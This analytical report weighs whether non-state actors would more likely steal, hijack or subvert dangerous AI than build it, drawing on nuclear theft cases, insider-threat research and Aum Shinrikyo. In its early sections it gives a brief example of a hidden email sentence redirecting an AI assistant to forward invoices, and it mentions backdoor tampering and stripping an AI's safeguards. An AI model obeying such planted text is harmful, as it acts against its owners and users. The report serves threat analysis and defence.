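# How non-state actors could get dangerous AI by seizing it or by building it

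## The claim and the terms it uses

A non-state actor is a person, group or company that acts without a government's direction. In discussions of AI security, the term mostly refers to terrorists, criminals and lone insiders who might use an AI system to break into computers, make a weapon, or take over machinery other people depend on. They lack a state's money and laboratories, so defending against them depends a good deal on how they would get such a system. For example, limits on computer chip sales do little to prevent theft, and a locked server room does nothing to stop a group from training its own model.

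The claim tested here is that a non-state actor could get dangerous AI by building it or seizing it, and that seizing is the main danger. Building means training a system through the actor's own effort, and seizing means stealing, hijacking or subverting a system that someone else built. The reason given is that building a leading system takes money, computers and skilled people that almost no such actor has, while seizing one takes a way to gain access to it.

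### Weights, services and agents

Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, programs in which many small units pass numbers to one another along connections of varying strength. To train one, a developer feeds it vast amounts of text, pictures or other examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths when the network makes mistakes. These strengths, called weights, determine what the trained model can do, and they are saved in a file. Anyone with that file and enough computers can run the model. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability existing at the time. In a study of how to protect weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) put the size of a frontier model's file in the terabytes.

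*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of ways developers share their models, from models that no outsider can use to models that anyone can copy and alter. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights secret. Customers use the model through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. The model runs in a data centre and only its answers are sent back. Because the weights stay in the data centre, the developer can filter requests and answers, watch for misuse and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Its developer permanently gives up those controls, because nobody can recall the copies.

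Distillation complicates the distinction between seizing and building. A developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model, and the student picks up some of the teacher's abilities even though the developer has never seen the teacher's weights. Distillation counts as building because it involves training, but it depends on a model that somebody else built.

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or company accounts. For example, an agent can compare fares and pay for a ticket, while a chatbot asked about the same trip would only write an itinerary. The tools may matter more to an attacker than the model, because an agent with access to a firm's accounts can do whatever those accounts allow.

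### Building, stealing, hijacking and subverting

The term "building" covers both a software firm that rents chips, collects legal documents and trains a model to draft contracts, and a terrorist group that takes the same steps with harmful intentions.

Stealing means taking a copy of a model's weights. For example, an engineer might copy the model file to a private drive in the week before joining a competitor. The company still has its model and may not notice the theft for months, and the engineer can run the copy without any of the company's safeguards.

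Hijacking means using a model without permission while it runs on its owner's or a customer's computers. For example, a stranger might find a company's password for an AI service and use the service at the company's expense. This access lasts until someone changes the password.

An attacker subverts an AI system by leaving it in place but making it act against its owner or users. For example, someone could send an email containing a hidden sentence that tells an AI office assistant to forward the month's invoices to an outside address. If the assistant reads the email and obeys, the sender has subverted it. An attacker can also subvert a model much earlier by secretly interfering with its development so that it later misbehaves on cue, which Bengio and colleagues call tampering.

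Someone who steals an AI system gains its abilities but has to find a use for them, while someone who subverts one may gain no new ability but gets a position inside a business or armed force, with whatever access the system already had. Motives therefore differ. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI models, rates terrorist organisations as moderately likely to attempt such tampering, either to spread their ideology to millions of users or to damage American military systems, but less likely than a state to succeed. It leaves financially motivated criminals off its list of leading suspects, on the ground that tampering is much less profitable than stealing weights or using ransomware. These are judgements about motive and means, not counts of incidents. The point about money applies less well to agents, because an agent that can make payments is worth subverting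 for the payments alone.

An insider is someone with authorised access who misuses it or is used by others. Insiders can be employees, contractors or customers' staff, and they don't have to be willing accomplices. An administrator who has been tricked is also an insider.

### What makes a capability dangerous

A dangerous capability is the ability to give serious help with cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or taking control of important systems such as a power grid. Help counts as serious only if a search engine or a textbook would not give it just as well.

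Developers already watch for risks from cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes both among the capabilities the company tracks as sources of severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, also covers radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Control of important systems is a different sort of danger because it depends less on how capable a model is than on what people have connected it to.

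Models with dangerous capabilities already exist. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of cybersecurity capability that the company labels "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that, given suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them without human direction, even in many systems with strong defences. The evidence on biological capabilities is less settled. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They also report that it remains unclear how much the difficulty of getting materials still hinders such novices.

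### Why seizing looks like the easier course

The main argument for the claim is that running a stolen model costs far less than training one. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars; the main training stage alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. RAND compared reported training costs, $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, with the cost of using a model once someone has its weights. A thief with the weights would need only the model's architecture (the plan of its connections) and the computing power to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief might infer it from them. RAND estimated the computing cost at under half a cent for about 750 words of text. These figures date from 2024, and the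 price per word leaves out the difficulty of finding suitable servers, but the gap is too wide for either point to change the comparison.

However, this comparison covers only the costs after a theft. It leaves out the difficulty of the theft itself, so it doesn't show that stealing a model is easier than building one. The cost of building can also change. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation and methods for spreading training across many sites have made some projects less dependent on huge central facilities and put powerful systems within reach of developers with fewer resources.

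In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a brief for the Washington think tank CSIS, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian expect terrorists to rely overwhelmingly on commercial models and openly available tools rather than build their own frontier systems. They describe most groups as cautious adopters because failure can be fatal to an organisation, experiments expose it to surveillance, and the old methods work. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. This supports the claim that non-state actors are unlikely to build dangerous AI, but it gives less support to the claim that seizing it is the main danger. A group that is content with what it can download or subscribe to has no reason to seize anything, so seizure is the main danger only if guarded models can do harm that freely available ones cannot.

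### Kallenborn and Ackerman on terrorists and superintelligence

In *Existential Terrorism*, the terrorism scholars Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) asked whether terrorists could wipe out humanity or cause a global collapse of civilisation, and described three possible pathways to either outcome.

An existential attack does the damage itself, either directly or through the reaction it provokes. According to the paper, a small group could manage this only with enormous leverage, meaning advanced technology or an unusual grasp of how to manipulate states. Engineered pathogens are the only existing weapons the paper considers even plausible for terrorists to make and use alone. It treats artificial superintelligence, an AI better than people at every cognitive task, as a possible future weapon. Whether terrorists could get one depends on what it takes to build. If a laptop and a connection to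 the cloud are enough, they are more likely to succeed. If it takes a massive data centre, advanced supercomputers or extraordinary programming skill, they could hardly acquire one. But a radicalised computer scientist with access to the data centre might build one there, which would make insiders a significant threat.

That insider does not fit neatly on either side of the claim, because the scientist builds a new system but uses someone else's machines. The example shows that raising the cost of building shifts attention to the few people who already have the equipment.

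Existential attacks can also be indirect, with terrorists exploiting what states already possess. Kallenborn and Ackerman write that "terrorists do not necessarily require their own weapons" to introduce a discussion of nuclear arsenals, in which intruders break into command systems or fool an early-warning system into reporting an attack. They add that an insider could help by bridging the gap between a secure network and the internet. The remark closely fits the claim, but they did not extend it to stolen AI models, so applying it to them is an argument by analogy.

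Existential spoilers are acts of sabotage against measures that hold off a catastrophe. The paper's examples include wrecking a mission to deflect an asteroid and removing the safeguards on a superintelligence. Spoilers need much less capability than an attack. Removing an AI's safeguards would take more technical understanding than bombing a summit, but the paper suggests that the necessary skill is probably not unusual among terrorist organisations or even lone actors. The obstacle is timing, since sabotaging an asteroid mission kills nobody unless an asteroid is on its way.

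The remaining pathway is systemic harm, which no one intends. A terrible but otherwise ordinary attack leads governments to neglect other dangers or to overreact. For instance, a state might remove a superintelligence's safeguards in its rush to use it against a terrorist group.

Kallenborn and Ackerman rated the chance that terrorists would cause such a catastrophe as "extremely low" for the near and medium term. They put the immediate risk from superintelligence at zero, since nobody had created one. They expected that risk to jump once somebody did and to grow as knowledge of the method spread, though controls and counterterrorism would help reduce it. Their shorter version of the argument, *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat* (Irregular Warfare Initiative, 2023), adds that breakthroughs other people make for benign purposes may one day lower the barriers enough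 for terrorists to overcome them.

Ackerman contrasted the two routes more directly in an interview with his university's news service, *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI* (Stone, 2023). He said terrorists might hack into an existing AI, such as one that controlled nuclear weapons, or create a malevolent AI and instruct it to destroy humanity. He called creating one potentially "extremely difficult" and highly speculative. He also judged spoilers, such as removing the safeguards that keep an existing AI from going rogue, to be much more plausible than terrorists causing existential harm directly, but again only if the underlying danger already exists.

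This gives the claim qualified support. Kallenborn and Ackerman were considering human extinction caused by a future superintelligence. For lesser harms, such as an attack on a hospital's computers, the condition that made spoilers so improbable mostly no longer applies. A model that can find and exploit flaws in well-protected systems is already in use, and the safeguards that keep criminals from using it could fail on any day. However, Kallenborn and Ackerman call their assessment preliminary, and they did not compare the record of people who tried to build with that of people who tried to steal.

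### Five questions for every case

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break the danger from catastrophic terrorism into a simple product:

Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

Their later claims about AI all depend on non-state actors first gaining access to capable systems, and they do not try to forecast when that will happen. They are more confident that AI-assisted planning will increase the number of attempted attacks and the share that succeed than that it will make attacks more severe, because the physical work of an attack remains hard. Getting the model is therefore one step among several, and we can learn little from a case unless we know how far the attacker got. We can ask the same five questions about thefts of weapons-usable material (highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, the hardest ingredients of a nuclear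 explosive to make), about the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which made its own nerve gas, and about break-ins at AI companies.

1. What did the attacker need? Money, skill, equipment and time all count, and so does luck. If thieves regularly needed as much as builders, the claim would fail.
2. Did an insider help? An outsider who has to defeat every lock is in a different position from a technician who has the keys.
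3. What capability did the attacker gain? Some intruders get a complete model and others a few hours of answers, and a thief may end up with something no better than a free download.
4. How long did it last? Stolen weights keep working for as long as the thief has computers to run them on, whereas a hijacked account can be dead by the afternoon.
5. What stopped the attacker, or would have? For weights, RAND grades the possible defences on a scale of security levels, from SL1, which should stop an amateur, to SL5, which should withstand a top-priority operation by a leading state. Most non-state actors fall well short of such a state, so the useful answer is often the cheapest measure that would have been enough.

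## Thefts of weapons-usable nuclear material

A group that wants a nuclear explosive needs highly enriched uranium (HEU) or separated plutonium, and it has almost no hope of making either. Enriching uranium takes a large plant full of specialised machines. Producing plutonium takes a reactor and a chemical plant to extract the plutonium from the used fuel. Both are state-scale projects, and no terrorist group has managed one. Nuclear material should therefore be the strongest case for the claim that seizing is the main danger.

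Nuclear security centres on weapons-usable material. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024), getting enough of it is the biggest barrier to a crude bomb, ahead of expertise. Building the bomb is also hard, but in 1977 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment already thought that a small group could possibly design one if it had the material. The National Academies expect such a bomb to be unreliable, weaker than a state's weapon and prone to going off by accident, but in a major city it could still kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Stealing a finished weapon would avoid some of these problems, but states guard their weapons more closely than some of their material, and at least the American ones have controls that prevent unauthorised use.

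### Four incidents

From May to September 1992, Leonid Smirnov stole HEU from the Luch institute in Podolsk, south of Moscow. He was a chemical engineer who had worked there for more than 25 years, and his job included weighing the material and handing it out to research teams. Inflation that year had outpaced his salary, and he had then read a newspaper article about people who stole 1,200 grams of uranium. He took home small vials of uranium powder, usually filling them while his colleagues were on a smoking break. In a 1996 interview with the American television programme Frontline, he said that the plant's accounts allowed for losses of about 3 percent in processing and that he kept his thefts within that margin. The exits had no radiation detectors, and nobody searched his bag. Investigators later put the total at 1,538 grams, enriched to 90 percent.

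Smirnov had no buyer and planned to walk around Moscow dropping hints to companies. He hoped to make $500, enough for a refrigerator and a stove. *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002) records that police caught him at Podolsk railway station on 9 October 1992, after he stopped to greet some neighbours whom they suspected of stealing batteries. A judge gave him three years' probation.

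Smirnov needed no money or accomplices for the thefts, and his job had already given him the skill. But he stole too little for a bomb, and he said himself that a buyer would have needed several times more. Camp's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider* counts 25 to 30 separate thefts, none of which the institute noticed. Camp argues that a two-person rule, under which nobody handles the material alone, combined with a stronger security culture and better physical checks, would probably have exposed or prevented the thefts.

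The break-in at Pelindaba was much more violent, but the raiders got no nuclear material. South Africa stores nearly a quarter of a ton of HEU at this research centre west of Pretoria, enough for several bombs. Shortly after midnight on 8 November 2007, four armed men cut through the perimeter fence, got past its high-voltage wires and shut off some of the alarms. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *The assault on Pelindaba*, they then stormed the emergency control centre. The woman on duty, who was covering the supervisor's shift, had brought her dog and her fiancé, an off-duty firefighter. The dog barked, the firefighter saw the intruders and his fiancée phoned for help. One of the men shot the firefighter in the chest before they fled. A second group, which had breached the fence elsewhere, also left. The raiders took only a mobile phone, which they soon threw away.

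The raiders' aim remains in dispute. The South African government called the raid a routine burglary, and a visiting team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found no evidence that sensitive nuclear areas had been under threat. But a private investigator working for the head of the site's operator concluded that the raiders had inside help and were probably after the uranium. People familiar with his unpublished March 2009 report described it to the Center for Public Integrity. Al Jazeera's *Spy Cables* covered leaked intelligence documents that blamed China. If that is correct, the raid was not the work of a non-state actor. More than seven years after the raid, the police had charged nobody.

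Pelindaba is therefore better evidence about the defences than about the attackers. A change of shift and a dog stopped the raid. Bunn writes in *Beyond Crises* that the site's security forces never engaged the team that reached the control centre. A South African official saw signs of negligence by some guards, according to the Sowetan's *No threat to reactor* (2008), and the operator suspended a group of them along with their manager.

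Y-12, in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had a far better reputation for security. It processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons, and planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 fiscal year. On 28 July 2012, three peace protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the outer wall of the building that holds most of the country's highly enriched uranium. They defaced the building and beat on it with a hammer.

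The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) lists many failures. One camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months. Another showed the protesters, but the officer operating it did not notice them. A second officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. False alarms were routine at the site, as the campaign group POGO noted in *Y-12 Drops Ball on Security Upgrades*. Guards who heard the hammering took it for maintenance work. About 20 minutes passed before the first officer reached the scene, and he did not notice the protesters until they walked up to his car and surrendered.

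The protesters neither wanted uranium nor got inside the building, so it is unknown how an armed team would have fared against the remaining defences. But the missing protection would have cost little compared with the site's budget. The Inspector General judged that one broken feature of the surveillance equipment would probably have revealed the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone if it had been working. Managers received a daily list of broken equipment but had let the backlog grow. The security contractor had also stopped its nightly interior patrols after being told to plan for a smaller budget. Within a day of the break-in, Y-12 had reclassified its cameras as critical equipment and begun the repairs.

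On 5 August 2014, somebody sabotaged reactor 4 at Doel, a Belgian nuclear power station. They opened a valve by hand, draining the lubricating oil from the reactor's turbine, and turned the valve's sign so that it still read "closed". The turbine seized up. The damage was in the non-nuclear part of the plant and released no radiation, but it kept the reactor offline until the end of the year. According to the Belgian broadcaster BRF, the repairs and the shutdown cost just under €140 million.

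Investigators never identified the saboteur, though the National Academies, in *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks* (2024), treat the case as the work of an insider. The plant had not properly limited each employee's badge to the areas that person needed to enter, and it had too few cameras near the valve, which left too many suspects. The authorities closed the file in 2022, and nobody has claimed responsibility. According to BRF, the energy expert Alex Polfliet argues that the plant had a wider security problem. He says that two of its workers went to Syria in 2012 to join Islamic State and that some 60 people lost their jobs on security grounds after the sabotage, but neither fact links anyone to the sabotage itself.

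### How many thefts involve insiders

The IAEA's database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material slipped out of control held 4,626 incidents for 1993 to 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Only 359 of them were likely to involve trafficking or malicious use. Most of the lost or stolen items were radioactive sources from industry and medicine, which cannot produce a nuclear explosion. For 1993 to 2018, the IAEA (2019) counted only 12 confirmed trafficking incidents with highly enriched uranium and two with plutonium.

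Bunn counts about 20 well-documented cases of theft and smuggling, more than the IAEA does, because he includes some that the governments concerned never confirmed to the agency, such as Smirnov's theft. Thefts of more than a kilogram are rare. The largest on Potter and Sokova's list was of 4.5 kilograms of uranium, enriched to only 20 percent, from a Russian naval shipyard in November 1993. In 1998 a group of employees at a nuclear site in Russia's Chelyabinsk region tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of nuclear material, potentially enough for a bomb, but the security service stopped them before anything left the site.

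Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that insiders carried out or assisted all thefts of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Bunn (2023), in *Insider Threats to Nuclear Security*, revised this to "nearly all". Bunn and Sagan suspect that insiders were also involved in the remaining cases, in which bulk material disappeared unnoticed. Potter and Sokova describe the typical thief of 1992 to 1995 as an employee who acted alone, needed money and had little idea how to find a buyer. The buyer usually turned out to be an undercover police officer or intelligence agent.

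These findings cover only known thefts. Of the 18 incidents in Potter and Sokova's table, 12 have no confirmed place of origin, which makes it hard to establish who took the material. Counting undetected thefts could raise or lower the share committed by insiders. An outsider usually leaves a cut fence or an injured guard, while an employee who adjusts the accounts may leave no sign, so insiders might account for an even larger share of undetected thefts than of known ones. But the known thieves were mostly amateurs, and Potter and Sokova warn that a more professional trade could also exist. Such a trade might use different methods.

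Poor accounting adds to the uncertainty. In 1996 the US Department of Energy listed 2.8 tons of plutonium as unaccounted for, and a later report added 3.2 tons of HEU. Bunn thinks it very likely that waste and overestimates of past production explain much of the gap and that nobody stole any of it, but the records are too poor to be sure. He is more suspicious about the hundreds of kilograms of HEU that seemed to be missing in the 1960s from NUMEC, a private company in Pennsylvania. He believes, on the balance of evidence, that senior managers took it for Israel. If he is right, insiders acting for a state carried out the largest theft on record.

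That leaves good grounds for treating insiders as the usual route and weak grounds for any exact percentage.

### The controls and what they cost

The surest safeguard against theft is to keep less material in fewer places. Under the "Megatons to Megawatts" programme, Russia diluted 500 tons of HEU into fuel for civilian reactors. Governments can also move material from weakly guarded sites to better guarded ones, or out of a country, but the owner has to agree. The United States offered South Africa $5 million worth of low-enriched uranium for its HEU, but South Africa refused, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Why is Pretoria so jealously guarding its fissile material?*.

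The next control is accounting, in which staff measure what enters a process, what leaves it and what remains, and investigate any discrepancy. This works because stolen uranium is missing from the stock, whereas copying a file of model weights leaves the original in place. Accounting is hardest at processing plants, because some powder or liquid always stays behind in pipes and ducts. Nearly all the known seizures seem to have involved material from such plants, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials*. Luch's allowance for losses was large enough to hide everything Smirnov took. Camp suggests that operators set limits low enough to reveal the loss of even a few grams.

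Belgium's nuclear regulator imposed a two-person rule on power stations after the sabotage at Doel. The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations* describes it as the "four eyes" principle, under which employees may enter certain areas only in pairs. The regulator also required more cameras and changes to the badges. The two-person rule would have made it harder for Smirnov and the Doel saboteur to act, since both seem to have needed to be alone for some time.

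Personnel reliability programmes check people before they get access and watch for signs of trouble afterwards. The Belgian regulator, FANC (2024), tells nuclear operators and transport companies to screen their staff and also draw up a programme against insider threats. Screening alone would probably not have caught Smirnov, who said he had never taken even a bolt from the plant before 1992.

Detection at borders is the last chance to catch material that has escaped earlier safeguards, and it has sometimes succeeded. Bulgarian customs officers found 10 grams of highly enriched uranium in a car in 1999, and Georgian authorities arrested a man carrying about 170 grams at the Sadahlo crossing in 2003.

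Experts put more emphasis on protecting material at its source because it is harder to control once it leaves. Guards at a facility know where the material is, how much there should be and who may handle it. After a theft, the police may know none of this, and may not even know that a theft has happened. Luck played a large part in the recoveries of the 1990s, including that of Smirnov's uranium. In Tengen, German police came across a small cache of plutonium while they were in a suspect's home on another matter. Physics Today reports that in more than half of thefts of radioactive material of any kind during transport, the material has not been recovered. The National Academies also conclude that, because material is hard to obtain, governments should reduce their stocks and guard the rest better.

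Guarding weapons-usable nuclear material is expensive. When Bunn wrote, in the years after the September 11 attacks, the US Department of Energy was spending about $1.8 billion a year on security, mostly for nuclear weapons and weapons-usable materials. It had spent an estimated $1.5 billion on a single round of upgrades in the late 1980s, but its security budgets were falling again within a few years. These sums cover protection at the source, and they don't show how much risk the same money would remove at a border. The Y-12 break-in also suggests that a large budget does little good if nobody repairs broken cameras.

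### Bunn and Sagan on insiders

Bunn and Sagan drew on failures in banks, armies, intelligence agencies and bodyguard units as well as nuclear facilities, because nuclear organisations seldom share information about their security incidents. They first warn against assuming that serious insider problems happen only elsewhere. Organisations that regard their staff as a carefully chosen elite are especially prone to this assumption. In 1984 two Sikh bodyguards killed Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister. She had kept Sikh guards close to her after a crackdown on Sikh separatists, although officials had suggested moving them to the outer perimeter. In one database of thefts from guarded non-nuclear sites, guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts.

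Background checks help less than managers expect. People change after they join an organization, and an honest person will sometimes give in to coercion. The vault at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland opened only if two managers worked together. In 2004 robbers kidnapped both managers' families and stole £26 million. A two-person rule offers little protection if an attacker can coerce both people.

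Managers also cannot count on colleagues to report warning signs. Sharif Mobley, whom Yemeni authorities arrested in 2010 over alleged links to al-Qaeda, had worked at five American nuclear power plants. He had called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told some of them to look out if a holy war came. None of them seems to have reported it, although the rules required them to. In a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure, 97 percent had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand.

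Bunn and Sagan also want facilities to prepare for insiders who work together. In a survey of nuclear security experts, most rated a single insider as a highly credible threat, but none rated a group of insiders that way. Yet groups carried out about a tenth of the crimes in one database, and the Chelyabinsk plot also involved a group. No single device is enough protection. Researchers who tested 120 types of tamper-indicating seals found that they could defeat every one without the usual inspections revealing it. Several layers of protection work better, in an organisation whose staff take security seriously. Bunn and Sagan quote a former US energy security chief, General Eugene Habiger, who said good security is 20 percent equipment and 80 percent culture.

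The guide covers only selected failures, so it can't show how often each control works. It does explain why cheap measures matter so much in the nuclear cases. A stronger fence would not have stopped Smirnov, who walked past every guard at Luch because he was supposed to be there.

### How likely nuclear terrorism is

Sceptics accept that thefts happen but doubt that they will lead to a terrorist bomb. The political scientist John Mueller made the best-known version of this case in *Atomic Obsession* (2010). He argued that a group would have to clear about 20 hurdles in a row, such as finding material, avoiding swindlers and informers, assembling a device and getting it to a target. Suppose it had an even chance at each, which Mueller considered generous. Its chance of clearing them all would be:

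(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000,000

The calculation is very sensitive to the odds at each step. With an 80 percent chance at each step, the overall chance of success is about 1 in 87. The steps also affect one another, since a well-placed insider could help a group past several at once, and more than one group may try. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the figure of one in a million is an illustration rather than an estimate.

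The historical record better supports the sceptics. The National Academies know of no terrorist group that has acquired a nuclear weapon or an improvised one, although al-Qaeda tried to steal material and recruit scientists. Potter and Sokova found no clear evidence of a well-developed black market in weapons-usable material. The IAEA still describes most traffickers as opportunistic and short of resources and skill. However, it has seen a few better-organised attempts in the past decade and does not know how many sales have succeeded.

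Supporters of strong security reply that the controls are part of the reason for this record. The National Academies call the probability of nuclear terrorism low, and credit both the difficulty of making a device and the programmes that keep material out of reach. They still call for vigilance because a single success would be so destructive. Expected harm depends on the number of attempts, the success rate and the severity, and here the severity is large enough to justify spending on an unlikely event. This argument shows that the record is a poor reason to remove the controls, though not that the danger is high or that every existing programme is worth its cost. Before 1970, American regulators relied on private companies to protect their HEU because it was valuable, and official reports from the period include a photograph of 48 kilograms of it sitting unguarded on a dolly at an airport.

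### Nuclear security in 2025 and 2026

Bunn describes the history of nuclear security as long complacency interrupted by shocks, and by 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, saw complacency returning. Roecker, its vice president for nuclear materials security, wrote in *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment* that attention to the subject was at its lowest point in decades. NTI's Nuclear Security Index, which scores how well countries protect nuclear materials and facilities, had for the first time shown conditions getting worse in the countries with the most to protect. Roecker attributed the decline to growing stocks of separated plutonium, less openness between governments, and more violence and instability. Progress on insider threats had stalled.

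He also thought the threat was becoming more complicated, citing renewed interest among extremist groups, more sophisticated attacks, state support for armed groups, the spread of nuclear power and the possible misuse of AI. One of his examples is Ethan Melzer, an American soldier who passed details of a military base in Turkey to an extremist group in 2020 so that it could attack his unit. The base reportedly housed American nuclear weapons. Unlike Smirnov, Melzer was an infiltrator from the start, having joined the army to serve the group's aims. A court sentenced him to 45 years in prison.

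The IAEA's figures to the end of 2025, published in March 2026, show no matching rise in thefts. Reports have fluctuated around 180 a year since 2007, and incidents with nuclear material have declined over the long term. The figures do show a weakness in transport, where nearly 70 percent of the thefts reported in the past decade took place, though most of the stolen items were ordinary radioactive sources. Countries report to the IAEA's database voluntarily, as the American Nuclear Society noted in *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). About 85 percent of the world's weapons-usable material is in military stocks, which NTI says lie outside international security mechanisms.

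## Aum Shinrikyo and the 2001 anthrax letters

The nuclear cases provide little evidence about how builders fare, because no terrorist group has been able to make weapons-usable material. Chemical and biological weapons allow a fairer comparison because they need much less industrial infrastructure. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent years trying to make both. In 2001, six years after the cult's best-known attack, someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a government laboratory.

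### What Aum had and what it achieved

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, founded Aum in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and many more in Russia, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations put its assets at more than $1 billion in *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). Members who wanted to reach a higher state of consciousness had to hand over everything they owned. The cult also ran noodle shops and a computer retailer, sold Asahara's bath water at $20 a bottle, and apparently collected $9.2 million from one town for agreeing to leave.

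Aum deliberately recruited scientists. It organised itself like a government, and its ministry of science and technology reportedly had more than 300 members. Masami Tsuchiya, who ran the sarin work, held a master's degree in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because the cult had better research facilities than his university.

Asahara had long predicted an apocalypse. After his candidates won almost no votes in the 1990 parliamentary election, he decided to bring it about. Some of the cult's ideas were fantasies, such as a machine to cause earthquakes. Its efforts to get nuclear weapons were more practical but failed. It bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium, and looked for weapons and technology in the former Soviet Union.

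The biological programme was a serious effort, but it failed completely. In 1990 members drove trucks around Tokyo and two American naval bases, spraying a liquid they believed contained botulinum toxin, a powerful nerve poison. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities didn't notice. One member had reportedly fallen into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. In 1993 the cult sprayed anthrax bacteria, of a kind used in vaccines, from a rooftop in a residential area. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

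Aum Shinrikyo had more success with chemical weapons. Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, counts three attacks with the nerve agent sarin. The first, an attempt in March 1994 to kill the leader of a rival sect, failed when the equipment malfunctioned and contaminated the attackers. On 27 June 1994 the cult released sarin in the town of Matsumoto, killing seven people. On 20 March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500.

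### Why money and degrees were not enough

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, gives the fullest explanation. His team interviewed and corresponded with former cult leaders, some of whom were on death row. Bleek, who worked on an early stage of the project, attributes much of the biological failure to a lack of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. For example, an experienced baker can feel when dough is ready in a way that a recipe cannot fully describe.

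Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had studied virology at doctoral level but had little experience with bacteria, which need different handling. Danzig said at the study's launch that such work takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe with familiar substances. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), which reports his remarks, adds that Aum could buy what its chemists needed on the open market. Tsuchiya and Endo had comparable degrees, but only Tsuchiya's training matched his task.

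Money could not close that gap. The cult used it to produce enormous quantities of a useless liquid without first getting good evidence that the liquid was poisonous. Bleek thinks Aum probably never obtained a dangerous organism, and that if it had, it would have failed at a later stage.

Part of the trouble was that a dozen or so senior members did much of the secret work themselves and exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. The cult also feared the police. When officers arrested three leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police knew nothing about. Danzig's team called the police pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax", yet even this occasional police attention made the cult shelve its programmes several times. Members had murdered a lawyer, his wife and their baby son in 1989. A determined investigation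 of those murders, or a prompt test of the 1993 samples, might have exposed the cult before it used sarin, without any special defence against chemical weapons.

Tacit knowledge matters for ordinary weapons too. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke describe how the Islamic State improved its vehicle bombs through years of trial and error in Iraq and Syria. Towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, the bombs got worse, mainly because so many of the group's skilled engineers had died.

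### The anthrax letters and the case against Bruce Ivins

In September and October 2001, somebody posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to news organisations in New York and Florida and to the senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died, including two workers at a Washington sorting office. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), another 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution. The spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, and one sorting centre stayed closed until March 2005.

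The investigation took seven years. Suspicion fell early on Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. Genetic tests later led the FBI to a flask of spores at the institute. The FBI cleared Hatfill because he had never had access to that flask. Bruce Ivins, a senior anthrax researcher, had created and looked after that batch of spores.

The Justice Department concluded that Ivins carried out the attacks alone. He had authorised access to the flask and the equipment. Just before each mailing he worked alone in the laboratory late at night, which was unusual for him, and he could give no good reason for it. The department also said he was one of very few anthrax researchers in the country who could have made such pure spores. For a motive, it cited his vaccine programme, which was close to failure before the attacks and recovered after them. Ivins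 took his own life in July 2008, before prosecutors had charged him, so no court tested the evidence.

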